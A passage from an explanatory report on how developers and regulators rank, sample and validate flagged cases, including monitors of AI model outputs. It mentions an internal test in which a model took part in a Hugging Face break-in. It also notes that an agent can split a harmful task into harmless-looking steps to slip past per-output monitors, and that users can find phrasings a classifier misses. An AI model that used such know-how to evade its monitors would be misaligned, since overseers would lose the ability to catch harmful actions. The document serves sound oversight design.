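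The card does not give these monitors' hit rate or the share of traffic they flag. It does report that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. Some of the blocked activity is harmless, so OpenAI lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

The monitor blocks outputs without waiting for a person to read them. For ChatGPT agent, biological-threat experts help decide which users to ban. For GPT-5.6, an account that reaches a set level of risk may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a manual one. Limited capacity for human review therefore affects how many dangerous users OpenAI can deal with more than how many flagged outputs it can block.

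OpenAI ran these tests itself, and has since published newer ones in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released in September. In a revision to the card's alignment section, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to a monitor that raises few alerts.

### Choosing the cut-off

A developer could limit the share of harmful outputs among those it lets through, instead of fixing the capture rate. One simple method is to treat the classifier's score as a probability and, for a 5% limit, let through everything that scores below 5%. Messoudi and Mansar, whose calibration results appeared earlier, found that simple rules of this kind exceeded the limit in roughly half of the settings where they could measure it.

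A statistical procedure called Learn Then Test exceeded the limit only 7.8% of the time. It needs labelled outputs that the developer has not used for training. The developer tests possible cut-offs in an order fixed beforehand, counting how many outputs each would let through and how many of those are harmful. For each one, the developer then calculates how likely so few harmful outputs would be if the true share were at the limit. If that chance is at most 10%, the cut-off passes and the developer tries the next one, stopping at the first failure. With a 5% limit, a cut-off that let through 45 outputs, none of them harmful, would just pass, since 0.95^45 is slightly below 10%.

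This kind of limit is almost useless for rare harms. Only 0.01% of the outputs in the example are harmful, so a service with no screening at all would meet a 5% limit, the strictest that Messoudi and Mansar tried. The developer should instead set a target for the capture rate, as OpenAI did for its topic classifier. The next section covers how to find out what the stages missed.

### Ordering the final list

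A developer can use past mistakes to decide what people should read first. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested this on automated verdicts about pairs of AI responses. People had compared each pair on four criteria, such as reasoning and style, and chosen an overall winner. The automated verdicts came from a fixed rule, with no AI judge involved. The rule averaged the four comparisons with equal weight and picked a winner whenever the average favored one response by a large enough margin.

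The rule produced 26,710 verdicts, and in 487 of them (1.8%) it picked the response the person had rejected. The researchers then asked how many of these errors would be among the 2,222 verdicts (8.32%) that people had time to check.

Their learned ranking used 18,674 earlier verdicts. For each pattern of results on the four criteria, it estimated the risk of error as:

risk = (past errors + 20 × average error rate) ÷ (past verdicts + 20)

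Adding 20 imaginary verdicts with the average error rate keeps a rare pattern from getting an extreme score because of one or two cases. The table compares this ranking with simpler ones by the share of the 487 errors that each would put in front of a reviewer:

| What people check first | 1% checked | 8.32% checked | 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 1.0% | 8.3% | 20.0% |
| Verdicts with the narrowest margin | 3.2% | 26.7% | 64.1% |
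| Verdicts where two criteria favour the winner, one opposes it and one is tied | 6.5% | 54.0% | 59.9% |
| Patterns with the most past errors (learned) | 13.7% | 53.2% | 75.5% |

The learned ranking found 53.21% of the 487 errors, or about 259, more than six times as many as random checking would find. A rule that needed no learning did just as well at that budget. The budget favored the rule, because the researchers set it at 2,222 verdicts, exactly the number that fit the rule's pattern. When people could check only 1% of verdicts, the learned ranking found twice as many errors as the rule.

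These percentages count errors that reach the queue, whether or not a reviewer would correct them. They also depend on what counts as an error. Including cases where the rule names a winner but the person saw a tie raises the total to 2,035 errors, and a ranking trained on that definition captures 32.2% of them at the same budget. The percentages measure wrong winners rather than harmful outputs, so a developer can use the same method but should not expect the same figures.

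A language model could order the list instead, but it needs clear instructions about trade-offs. In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol pairs of responses in which each response was better on different criteria, without telling it how to weigh the criteria. It chose a winner in 176 of 400 trials, and in 119 of those it gave no reason for favouring one criterion over another. When instructed to withhold a verdict in such cases, it always did. A model ranking flagged outputs may have to compare a detailed answer to a mildly dangerous request with a vague answer to a very dangerous one, so the developer should state how to weigh severity against detail, ideally in terms of the value of review.

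The order of two outputs can also affect which one the model picks. GLM-4-9B, a small model, picked whichever response came first in 766 of 1,345 conflicting pairs, even after the researchers swapped them. A developer that ranks outputs by comparing pairs should therefore run each comparison in both orders.

### Delay and backlog

A check must be fast to stop an answer before the user sees it. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the models' internal activity as they generate text. If that activity suggests a harmful answer, the service pauses the text while a separate check determines whether it can continue. If 1% of answers triggered a three-second check, the average delay across all answers would be 0.03 seconds, but each affected user would wait three seconds.

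Slower checks can run afterwards. OpenAI's developer documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes asynchronous monitoring that triggers alerts for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. The check can use a stronger model without causing delays, but an agent may finish a harmful action before anyone sees the alert.

The acceptable delay depends on the harm. OpenAI expects that someone seeking help with a biological weapon would need to keep probing its models for weeks or months, so reviewing the account a day later could still prevent the harm. An agent may need only hours to break into a computer network.

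A monitor also has to run wherever dangerous behavior could occur. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This seems to imply that those safeguards were not active during the internal test that led to it.

Human review can fall behind quickly. If 286 outputs reach the list every day and people read 100, about 5,600 will be waiting after 30 days, which would take another 56 days to read even if no more arrived. Reviewers who read in order of arrival would soon be reading outputs that were weeks old. It is better to rank new and old outputs together each day, lower the rank of those that it is too late to act on, and record how many are never read.

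### Tired reviewers

Reviewers will also miss some of the harmful outputs they read. If they recognise 80%, they would find 24 by random reading instead of 30. OpenAI's accounts of its human review include no accuracy figures, so it is unclear what percentage is realistic.

Reviewers probably become less accurate as they tire, and when nearly everything they read is harmless. In the original example, three in ten outputs on the final list are harmful. If the stronger model had a false-alarm rate of 10%, about one in 13 would be, and a reviewer might start to skim. False alarms could then both crowd out harmful outputs and make reviewers less likely to notice the ones that remain.

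A developer can measure this by mixing known harmful outputs into the queue. Ten a day would take up a tenth of the reading time and give 200 test cases in 20 working days. Reviewers who read from the top of a ranked list find fewer harmful outputs towards the end, partly because fewer remain. The known cases should appear at random positions, so that they show whether tiredness is also a cause.

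### Grouping outputs by account or episode

Harmful outputs often come from the same accounts. Suppose the 100 harmful outputs in the example come from 20 accounts with five each, while the 200 false alarms come from 200 different accounts. After both models have run, each of the 20 accounts has about four outputs on the list. If the developer puts the accounts with the most flags first, reviewers can read all 86 harmful outputs on the list and still have time for 14 others. If two outputs are enough to judge an account, reviewers could judge all 20 accounts by reading 40 outputs.

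A small test at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. The company ran its enforcement process on two days of traffic from the people it had hired to attack ChatGPT agent. The process put every attacker active in that period in the high-risk queue for human review, and staff banned their accounts. But the attackers were unusually persistent, so the test shows little about whether the process would catch a user who makes one dangerous request.

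Grouping outputs can also reveal harm that no single output shows. An agent may break a harmful task into dozens of steps that each look routine, so it is better to review the whole *episode*, meaning everything the agent did on that task. GPT-5.6's safeguards include automated checks for unsafe patterns across conversations.

False alarms can also cluster in particular accounts. A virology laboratory or a security team may trigger more flags in a day than an attacker does in a month. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in areas where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm, and it has expanded programmes that give verified users more freedom. One account may also serve thousands of people if it belongs to a company that builds on the model. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, so it can act against one person without cutting off the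 rest.

Grouping outputs by account helps less when the misses within an account are related. If each of five harmful outputs had an independent 50% chance of being flagged, the classifier would flag at least one 97% of the time. But if the user has found a way of phrasing requests that the classifier does not recognise, it may miss all five.

The developer should report its capture rate by account as well as by output. If one account produced 80 of the 100 harmful outputs and 20 others produced one each, catching only the first account would give a capture rate of 80% by output but less than 5% by account.

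## Testing whether the score finds the right cases

After a year, the regulator can compare its scores with the results of 50 reviews. Suppose it found the following:

| Type of review | Reviews | Faults found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Discretionary | 22 | 5 | 23% |
| Random, from the other 958 systems | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The score and the staff together chose 42 systems, and 13 of them (31%) had a fault. Whether that is a good result depends on how many faults remain among the systems nobody reviewed.

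### Measures for a fixed budget

A regulator that can do 50 reviews needs to know how its score performs over about that many. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of bank clients who may move their money elsewhere, takes this approach because bank staff can only look at the clients near the top of the list. It emphasises the hit rate in the top 1%, the capture rate in the top 5%, and the *lift*, which is the hit rate divided by the base rate. For the 42 systems that the score and staff chose, the main measures are:

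| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often did a review find a fault? | Hit rate | 31% |
| What share of all faults did the reviews find? | Capture rate | 13 out of an unknown total |
| How much better was this than random selection? | Lift | 31% divided by an unknown base rate |
| Were the probabilities right? | Calibration | 13.4 faults expected, 13 found |
| Were the reviews worth their cost? | Net benefit | 1,760 staff-days |

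The calibration row uses assumed average scores of 45% for the 20 mandatory reviews and 20% for the 22 discretionary ones, which gives 20 × 0.45 + 22 × 0.20 = 13.4 expected faults. This is only a basic check, because scores that are too high for some systems and too low for others can still add up to the right total.

The last row follows a recommendation by Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They assess 32 measures and argue that accuracy alone cannot show whether a model is worth using, so researchers should also report a measure that accounts for the consequences of mistakes, such as *net benefit*. In the earlier break-even example, a review took 20 staff-days and prevented an average loss of 200 staff-days if the system had a fault. The 42 reviews therefore had a net benefit of 13 × 200 − 42 × 20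 = 1,760 staff-days. With a base rate of 4%, 42 random reviews would have lost about 500 staff-days.

F1, a popular measure, combines the hit rate and the capture rate into a single number. Van Calster and colleagues applied two tests to the 32 measures, and only F1 failed both. A model with wrong probabilities can get a better F1 than one with the right probabilities, and F1 doesn't weigh missed cases and false alarms by how serious their consequences are.

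All of these results are uncertain because the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 19% to 64% for the mandatory reviews and from 8% to 45% for the discretionary ones. The regulator can't yet conclude that the mandatory reviews were better targeted.

### How a good ranking statistic can mislead

Developers of a score often report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking measure from the earlier calibration table. AUROC is the chance that a faulty case scores higher than a sound one. It measures ranking across the whole list, but the regulator acts only on the highest-scoring cases.

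Suppose the regulator is choosing between two scores for its 1,000 systems, 40 of which are faulty. Score A puts all the faulty systems in places 51 to 90. Score B puts 20 of them in the first 20 places and the other 20 in the last 20.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Faults in the top 50 | 0 | 20 |

Score A has an excellent AUROC because each faulty system ranks above 910 of the 960 sound ones, but 50 reviews would find no faults. Score B has the same AUROC as guessing, yet 50 reviews would find half of the faults. Real scores are rarely this extreme. *A baseline for unsupervised advanced persistent threat detection in system-level provenance* (2019) gives a milder example from computer security, in which half of the attacks are in the top ten and half are at rank 100,000. The AUROC is at most about 0.75, although the top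 ten could be very valuable to an analyst.

AUROC also stays the same when faults become rarer, while the hit rate falls. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on violence prediction, describes a tool with an AUROC of about 0.70. Roughly 70% of its high-risk labels are correct if half of the people assessed go on to be violent, but only about 10% are correct if 3% do.

Some researchers therefore add *average precision*, which averages the hit rate at each point in the list where another faulty case appears. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) divides average precision by the base rate to show the improvement over random selection. This measure correctly ranks Score B above Score A. But Score A still comes out almost seven times as good as random selection (0.27 ÷ 0.04), because it places the faulty systems only just outside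 the top 50.

Van Calster and colleagues reject the claim that AUROC is misleading when cases are rare. They say it measures how well a model separates two groups, which is useful to know, but no AUROC value shows that a model is useful. They also object that the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates, has no clear interpretation. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) likewise says the claim that AUROC cannot detect a poor capture rate is unfounded. AUROC and average precision can both help compare scores when the budget may change. But if the regulator knows it will do about 50 reviews, it should give most weight to the results at that number.

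### Why high-scoring cases are not enough

To calculate an AUROC or a capture rate, the regulator also needs to know about faults in low-scoring systems. If 27 of the 958 systems that the score and staff passed over are faulty, the 42 chosen reviews found 13 of 40 faulty systems, a capture rate of 33%. If 247 are faulty, they found 13 of 260, or 5%. The results of the 42 reviews would be the same in both cases, and more reviews at the top of the list would not show which is true.

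*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) shows how many real cases can fall below a cut-off. It studied security flaws in *skills*, packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. Automated tools picked out 12,847 suspicious skills, and a classifier then judged them. The classifier had low confidence about 1,203, and the researchers left these out of their count of vulnerable skills. When they examined 50 of the 1,203 by hand, 22 were vulnerable. If those 50 were typical, the count left out about 530 vulnerable skills. The check covers only skills the tools had already flagged, so it does not measure flaws in the rest.

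### What eight random reviews can show

The eight random reviews are the regulator's only evidence about the 958 systems. If a share p of these systems is faulty, the chance that eight random reviews find no fault is about (1 − p)^8, which falls to 5% when p is 31%. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore 31%, or about 299 missed faults.

With 299 missed faults, the capture rate would be 4%. The upper bound on the fault rate also equals the hit rate among the 42 chosen systems, so the first year's results barely rule out that the score and staff did no better than chance. Even if there were 27 missed faults, the regulator had an 80% chance of finding none. It should therefore report "0 to 299 missed faults" rather than "none found".

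Five years of random reviews would be more informative. If all 40 found no fault, the upper bound would drop to about 7%, or 69 missed faults. If the other reviews still found 13 faults a year, the capture rate would be at least 16% and the lift almost 4. Pooling the years only makes sense if the share of faulty systems stays about the same, which is doubtful when developers keep changing their models.

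For larger samples, the upper bound after finding no faults is about 3 divided by the number of reviews. A bound of 1%, or about ten missed faults, would take 300 random reviews, which would use the regulator's whole budget for six years.

If one of the first eight random reviews does find a fault, that rate of 12.5% suggests about 120 faulty systems among the 958. The total would be about 133, of which the score and staff found 13, so their capture rate would be near 10%. The estimate of 120 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3 to about 500. One such fault would justify more random reviews the following year, but it would not be enough reason to abandon the score.

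These numbers are valid only if systems are chosen for review at random. Staff must not replace an awkward system with an easier one, and they should not be able to waive a random review. GAO recommended the same rule to CBP in 2004. Reviewers should also look equally hard at every system. A reviewer who knows that a system scored 2% may stop searching early, so it is better to hide the score. Similarly, the reviewer who checked an AI's labeling of research papers in *Governance by Evidence* (2025) saw the source text but not the labels.

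Random reviews can also provide training data for the next score, and tax agencies use random audits to estimate what their ordinary audits miss. Later sections cover these uses.

### Sampling by score band

The regulator can sometimes learn more from the same number of reviews by dividing the cases into bands and drawing a random sample from each. This method, called *stratified sampling*, lets the regulator sample more heavily where faults are likely and then correct for the uneven sampling.

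The correction weights each reviewed case by the inverse of its probability of selection, so a case with a 1 in 10 chance of review represents ten cases. The estimated number of faults is the sum of the weights of the faulty cases found. In the first-year example, each of the 42 chosen systems represents only itself and has a weight of 1. Each of the eight random ones has a weight of 958 ÷ 8, or about 120, which is where the estimate of 120 faults came from.

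Suppose the regulator splits the 958 systems into the 158 with the highest scores, which average 8%, and the other 800, which average 1.8%. A standard rule called *Neyman allocation* divides the sample in proportion to the size of each band times its standard deviation. Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, derives a version of it for rare events. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)):

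upper band: 158 × √(0.08 × 0.92) = 43

lower band: 800 × √(0.018 × 0.982) = 106

The regulator should therefore take about two of its eight random reviews from the upper band and six from the lower one. Each faulty system found in the upper band would then represent 158 ÷ 2 = 79 faulty systems, and each one found in the lower band would represent 800 ÷ 6 = 133. If the scores are wrong, this division will be inefficient, but the weighted estimate will still be right on average. If staff instead pick a few systems that seem typical of each band, rather than choosing at random, the estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased, as Singh shows.

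The benefit is small with only eight reviews, which a proportional division would have split about one and seven. The method is far more useful to a developer with thousands of outputs to check. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated this method and simple random sampling for a model that finds paragraphs about topics such as wages. Both gave an average estimated capture rate of about 95%, but drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

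Researchers often sample extra cases near the cut-off, where a model makes more mistakes. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) looked for people who appeared in both the training and test data of face recognition systems. The researchers first checked ten possible matches from each of six score bands, then 20 more from each of the two bands nearest the cut-off, and weighted the results by band size. But all of these matches scored above the cut-off, so the sample could measure false alarms but not misses. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) notes that how a validation sample is drawn determines which kinds of error it can measure.

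### Finding the outputs that screening missed

In the earlier screening example, the classifier misses five of the 100 harmful outputs in each day's million. Those five are among the 989,906 outputs it does not flag. If people read 1,000 of the unflagged outputs at random and found nothing harmful, the upper bound on missed harmful outputs would still be about 3,000 a day.

Sampling by score could do better. Suppose that four of the five missed outputs score just below the cut-off, in a band of 20,000 outputs. The stronger model could check the whole band for $200 a day, and it would flag about 400 harmless outputs and three or four harmful ones. If people read a random 40 of the flagged outputs each day, they would find about 11 harmful ones in a month. Because they read about a tenth of the flagged outputs, the developer would multiply by ten and estimate 110 missed outputs a month, or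 just under four a day. This estimate is slightly too low because the stronger model also misses some harmful outputs. The developer would almost certainly not find the fifth missed output, which is somewhere among the other 970,000.

The stronger model's own misses are easier to find. Of the roughly 9,800 outputs it clears each day, nine or ten are harmful, or about one in 1,000. Reading 100 of the cleared outputs a day would find about three of these misses in a month, but it would use up the example's whole budget for human review. A developer could do this for one month a year, or spread a smaller sample over the whole year.

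It might seem easier to estimate the number of harmful outputs from the classifier's flags, using its known error rates. The standard formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, is:

harmful outputs = (flagged outputs − false-alarm rate × all outputs) ÷ (capture rate − false-alarm rate)

With 10,094 flagged outputs, a capture rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the corrected count is 94 ÷ 0.94 = 100, which is right. But if the developer believes the false-alarm rate is 0.99%, the corrected count is 206, and if it believes the rate is 1.01%, the count is −6. The same problem arose in *Counting the Uncounted*, which used the model Jev to search police crash reports for documented pregnancies and harm to fetuses. According to the paper, when only about one report in 1,000 is a true case, a corrected count is meaningless unless the false-alarm rate is close to zero.

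### The 2012 audit of customs targeting

CBP has millions of shipments to learn from each year, but it also struggled to measure its score's performance. GAO reported in 2012 that, from summer 2011 to spring 2012, the score had classed as high risk 6.3% of the examined shipments in which officers found a potential threat and 3.6% of those in which they found none.

The first figure is a capture rate for the high-risk class, so 93.7% of the shipments with a potential threat had scored medium or low. The second is a false-alarm rate. Neither is a hit rate, although the summary in GAO's report words them as if they were shares of the high-risk shipments. A high score was 1.75 times as common among shipments with a potential threat as among those without one. If an AI regulator's scores had the same likelihood ratio, a high score would raise the probability of a fault from 4% to only about 7%.

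These figures have two serious limitations. The first is that CBP had no true threat on record, so it had to count substitutes. These were shipments whose contents or circumstances seemed similar to those of a terrorist shipment, as defined by a consulting firm in 2006. GAO noted that nobody could check whether the substitutes were valid. The score may be better or worse at finding real weapons than at finding the contraband used as a substitute.

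The other limitation is that CBP calculated both figures from examined shipments, which were not a random sample because only high-risk shipments had to be examined. Suppose officers examined every high-risk shipment and one in 25 of the rest, chosen at random. That rate is close to the 4.13% of containers that CBP scanned in fiscal year 2011. Each examined shipment that was not high-risk would then represent 25 shipments. Out of every 1,000 threats found, the 63 in high-risk shipments would count once and the other 937 would count 25 times. The capture rate across all shipments would be about 0.3%, not 6.3%.

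Officers did not choose shipments at random, though. If they were good at spotting threats among lower-scoring shipments, they would have found more of them than random selection would, making the score look worse than it was. If a lower-scoring shipment with a threat was twice as likely to be examined as a harmless one, high scores would really be about 3.6 times as common among threatening shipments, instead of 1.75 times. The published figures are too limited to show which ratio is closer to the truth.

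GAO also criticised how CBP managed the score. CBP had set no targets, so it could not say whether 6.3% was low enough to require changes. It had planned to measure performance every quarter but did not for 18 months after introducing a new version in early 2011. It then calculated the results for all the quarters at once to prepare for an already scheduled conference on updating the rules. CBP officials said staff had not always been available for the work after a consultant's contract ended.

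CBP designed five candidates for the 2011 version and seriously considered two. It compared the workload that each would create, but it could not show GAO any evidence that its choice was more accurate than the other candidate or the version it replaced. GAO concluded that the capture rates of the old version (about 20%) and the new one (generally below 10%) could not be compared, because CBP had changed its method of measurement between the two. CBP could have avoided this problem by running both versions on the same shipments.

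CBP had a random inspection programme that could have helped test the score. According to GAO's *Cargo Container Inspections* (2006), CBP planned to examine 30,000 randomly selected shipments that fiscal year, but its computer systems could not compare the results with those of inspections prompted by the score. CBP introduced a system for recording examination findings in 2008. The 2012 audit says this made CBP better able to analyse them, but it reports no comparison between the score and random selection.

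### What CBP changed

CBP adopted a new procedure in May 2015, about two years later than it had told GAO it would. GAO reports that managers must now compare any proposed version of the score with the existing one before deciding whether to adopt it. The procedure also sets a performance target, and CBP must review the score if it misses the target for two quarters in a row. *Maritime Security* (Grover, 2016), which is testimony to Congress, describes the same changes.

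GAO accepted these steps, but neither account includes a new capture rate or the target, so the public record doesn't show whether the score has improved. GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) found that the Department of Homeland Security still had not fully assessed its overall approach to securing ships and cargo. The report's recommendations were about the Coast Guard's goals and measures, not CBP's score.

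### Replacing a score

Before introducing a new score, an AI regulator could test it on past reviews. This can catch obvious mistakes without new reviews, but the old score helped to choose the past ones. Most systems that only the new score ranks highly will therefore have no verdict, so the test leaves out many of the cases where the two scores disagree. The new score may also look too good if the regulator used the same reviews to build it.

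A test on later data is more reliable. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a separate study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. A regulator could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the new score before the test year begins, so that the year's results cannot influence it.
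2. Write down the main measure, the target and the rule for choosing between the two versions.
3. Score all 1,000 systems with both versions on the same day, using the same data, and list the top 42 under each.
4. Review every system that is on both lists, and a random half of those that are on only one.
5. Compare the estimated number of faults on each list, then repeat the test on a fixed schedule.

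Suppose 30 systems are on both lists, including all 20 whose review is mandatory, and each list has 12 systems that the other doesn't. The regulator reviews the 30 shared systems and six from each group of 12, which leaves eight of its reviews for the random sample. Faults in the shared systems count equally for both versions, so they don't affect the comparison. Suppose the regulator finds one fault among the six systems that only the old version chose and three among the six that only the new version chose. Each of these faults counts double because the regulator reviewed half of each group. The new version would then have found an estimated four more faults than the old one.

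Even this would be weak evidence, because if the two versions were equally good, the new one would still lead by 3 to 1 or better about 31% of the time. The regulator could run both for another year or two. If it has to decide sooner, it should set a rule in advance for which version to choose in a near tie. It might choose the simpler one, or the one whose reasons are easier to explain to developers.

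Both lists should be the same length, because a version that selects more systems will usually find more faults. A version's effect on workload is a separate question from its accuracy.

CBP's rule about two missed quarters would not suit a regulator with so few reviews. Suppose the target is a hit rate of 20%, and score-selected and random reviews together normally achieve 26%. In a quarter with 12 reviews, the regulator would miss the target more than a third of the time by chance alone. A yearly check, with results pooled over several years, would be less likely to raise a false alarm. The regulator should also retest after adding an important new data field, or when many systems on the list have changed their underlying models.

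### Harms too rare to validate against

The most serious harms may have no confirmed cases. If only one of the 958 low-scoring systems had a catastrophic fault, eight random reviews a year would take about 120 years on average to reach it. No realistic budget would pay for enough reviews to measure a capture rate for such a fault.

CBP officials told GAO in 2006 that a rule hasn't necessarily failed when an inspection finds nothing, because the rule might matter only when someone ships a weapon. They were right, but someone could use the same argument to defend a useless rule forever. An AI regulator therefore needs other ways to test rules that have never caught anything.

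The regulator can test the score on less serious faults that have the same cause as the serious ones. For example, a system that makes small payments without permission may have the same weakness as one that could empty a company's account. This is the same approach as CBP's substitute threats, and it has the same limitation. Using several different substitutes would help. If the score finds one kind well but two others poorly, the regulator has less reason to trust it to find the more serious harm.

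A regulator can also test the score on invented cases. By May 2007, CBP had run about 26,000 mock shipments through its system and used the results to adjust it. A regulator could ask outside experts to write declarations for 50 fictional dangerous systems, without showing them the scoring rules, and see how many would rank in the top 42. Such a test can quickly expose a missing rule or a software error, but it covers only dangers that the experts can imagine.

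Terrorism experts had also suggested that CBP secretly simulate a realistic attack. An AI regulator could do something similar by having a cooperating developer register a system with a planted fault, in a closed test environment, without telling the reviewers. This would test the reviewers as well as the score. If the score ranked the system highly but the full review missed the fault, the regulator would know that a better ranking could not solve the problem.

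## How a score learned from past findings becomes biased

Once the regulator has several years of completed reviews, it can start to replace its experts' guesses with weights learned from its own findings. But past findings depend on where reviewers looked and what they noticed, as well as on where the faults were. A score that learns from them can go wrong in four ways:

1. The training data count unreviewed cases as clean.
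2. Reviewers choose cases using information that the score lacks.
3. Reviewers detect a larger share of the faults in one group than in another.
4. The score predicts the wrong target, such as complaints instead of faults.

Unreviewed cases and hidden information cause problems because of *selective labels*, meaning that the regulator knows the true answer only for cases that someone chose to review. Unequal detection and a poor target are forms of *label bias*, a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome that matters. It helps to distinguish these four problems because a fix for one can leave the others in place or make them worse.

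### Two groups with the same fault rate

Suppose a developer has two groups of outputs, A and B, with 100,000 outputs in each. The groups could be two languages or two kinds of customer. In each group, 1,000 outputs (1%) have a fault. Reviewers read a random 10% of A and a random 2% of B, and they notice 80% of the faults in the outputs they read.

In A, reviewers read 10,000 outputs containing 100 faults and record 80 of them. In B, they read 2,000 outputs containing 20 faults and record 16. If the developer labels every unreviewed output as clean, it will count 80 faults per 100,000 outputs in A and 16 in B. A then looks five times as risky as B only because reviewers read five times as many of its outputs.

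Training only on the reviewed outputs removes the gap between A and B. The recorded fault rate is then 80 out of 10,000 in A and 16 out of 2,000 in B, or 0.8% in both. This is below the true rate of 1% because reviewers miss a fifth of the faults in each group.

Now suppose reviewers notice only 40% of the faults in B, perhaps because they are less fluent in its language. They record eight faults in 2,000 outputs, or 0.4%, so A looks twice as risky even when only reviewed outputs are compared. Nobody could detect the mistake from the records, because a group with half as many faults and 80% detection would produce the same 0.4%. More reviews by the same people would reduce the uncertainty around that figure without correcting it.

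Information that reviewers have but the score lacks can bias the score in the opposite direction. Suppose reviewers can see an account's history, but the score uses only the text of each output. In each group, 2,000 outputs come from accounts with a suspicious history, and 5% of those outputs have a fault. The other 98,000 contain 900 faults. In B, reviewers have time to read only the outputs from suspicious accounts. In A, they read those and a random 8,000 of the rest. If they notice 80% of the faults in what they read in both groups, they record 80 faults in B, a rate of 4%, and about 139 in A, a rate of 1.4%. B then looks almost three times as risky as A, even though both groups have the same fault rate.

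| Situation | Faults recorded in A and B | Gap if unreviewed outputs count as clean | Gap on reviewed outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, equal detection | 80 and 16 | A looks 5 times as risky | None |
| Random choice, half the detection in B | 80 and 8 | A looks 10 times as risky | A looks twice as risky |
| Suspicious accounts first, equal detection | 139 and 80 | A looks 1.7 times as risky | B looks 2.9 times as risky |

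The true fault rates are equal in every row. If the developer instead trained the score to predict which outputs reviewers would choose to read, A would look five times as risky in all three.

### What a score learns from reviewed cases

A regulator wants to know how likely a system with certain features is to have a fault. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on reviewed cases estimates this probability only for cases that a person thought worth reviewing.

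The weighting described in the earlier section on testing corrects for this bias only if every kind of case has some chance of review. If reviewers never examine systems without internet access, no weight can make up for the missing results, and the model's scores for those systems are extrapolated from other systems. The correction also fails if reviewers choose cases using information that helps predict faults but isn't in the data.

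De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. Their data covered 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with over 800 variables for each. They could see whether a child was later placed outside the home only if a worker had chosen to investigate, a problem known as selective labels. In the real data, a model trained on investigated calls gave fairly low scores to the calls that workers would confidently have dismissed, so selective labels seem to have done little damage there.

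The researchers then altered the labels to imitate workers who correctly dismissed a large group of harmless calls. A model trained on the remaining investigated calls did not learn that the dismissed ones were harmless. This problem did not show up when the researchers tested the model on investigated calls, only when they added the dismissed calls.

Counting unreviewed cases as clean can be right when experts have good reasons for never choosing those cases, but it is dangerous when the experts all overlook the same kind of problem. The records of past choices look the same in both situations.

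### When harmless-looking cases become a warning sign

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, report a medical example of selection on hidden information. They trained three models to predict, from recordings of the heart's electrical activity (electrocardiograms, or ECGs), which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Only an invasive test can confirm that need, so they trained the models on patients whom doctors had chosen to test.

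Among tested patients, the models ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, the researchers checked the scores against heart attacks, deaths and other serious cardiac events in the next 30 days. There the AUROC was 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing. The change of outcome may explain some of the drop, since not every missed case leads to such an event and some events have other causes, but it would not by itself explain why the ranking reversed.

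This is probably because some heart disease does not show on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as chest pain or a blood result. Tested patients with normal ECGs therefore often have heart disease. The model learns to associate a normal ECG with higher risk, even though a normal ECG indicates lower risk among untested patients.

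A simulation in the same paper shows how large the effect can be. It assumes that this hidden disease is equally common at every ECG reading. At the most reassuring reading, doctors test about 82% of patients with hidden disease and 14% of those without it, so the odds of hidden disease are about six times as high among tested patients as among all patients with that reading. At the most worrying reading, doctors test 90% of both groups, so the odds are the same among tested patients as among all patients. The researchers calculated the risks exactly instead of training a model on samples, so a larger dataset would not have reduced the bias.

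The choice of target also mattered. Models trained on kinds of heart disease that are visible on an ECG still ranked untested patients fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the ECG, had an AUROC of 0.310.

The same thing could presumably happen to a score for AI systems. Suppose staff review systems with few declared tools and users only when a former employee complains. Those complaints will often be right, so many of the systems reviewed this way will have faults. A score trained on declared data alone could then associate having few tools with danger and rank hundreds of simple, sound systems near the top.

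### Why a heavily reviewed group can look safer

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a score trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias, although many people expect the score to repeat it. In the paper's model, police officers search a pedestrian when the probability that the person is carrying contraband reaches a threshold. Biased officers set a lower threshold for African Americans.

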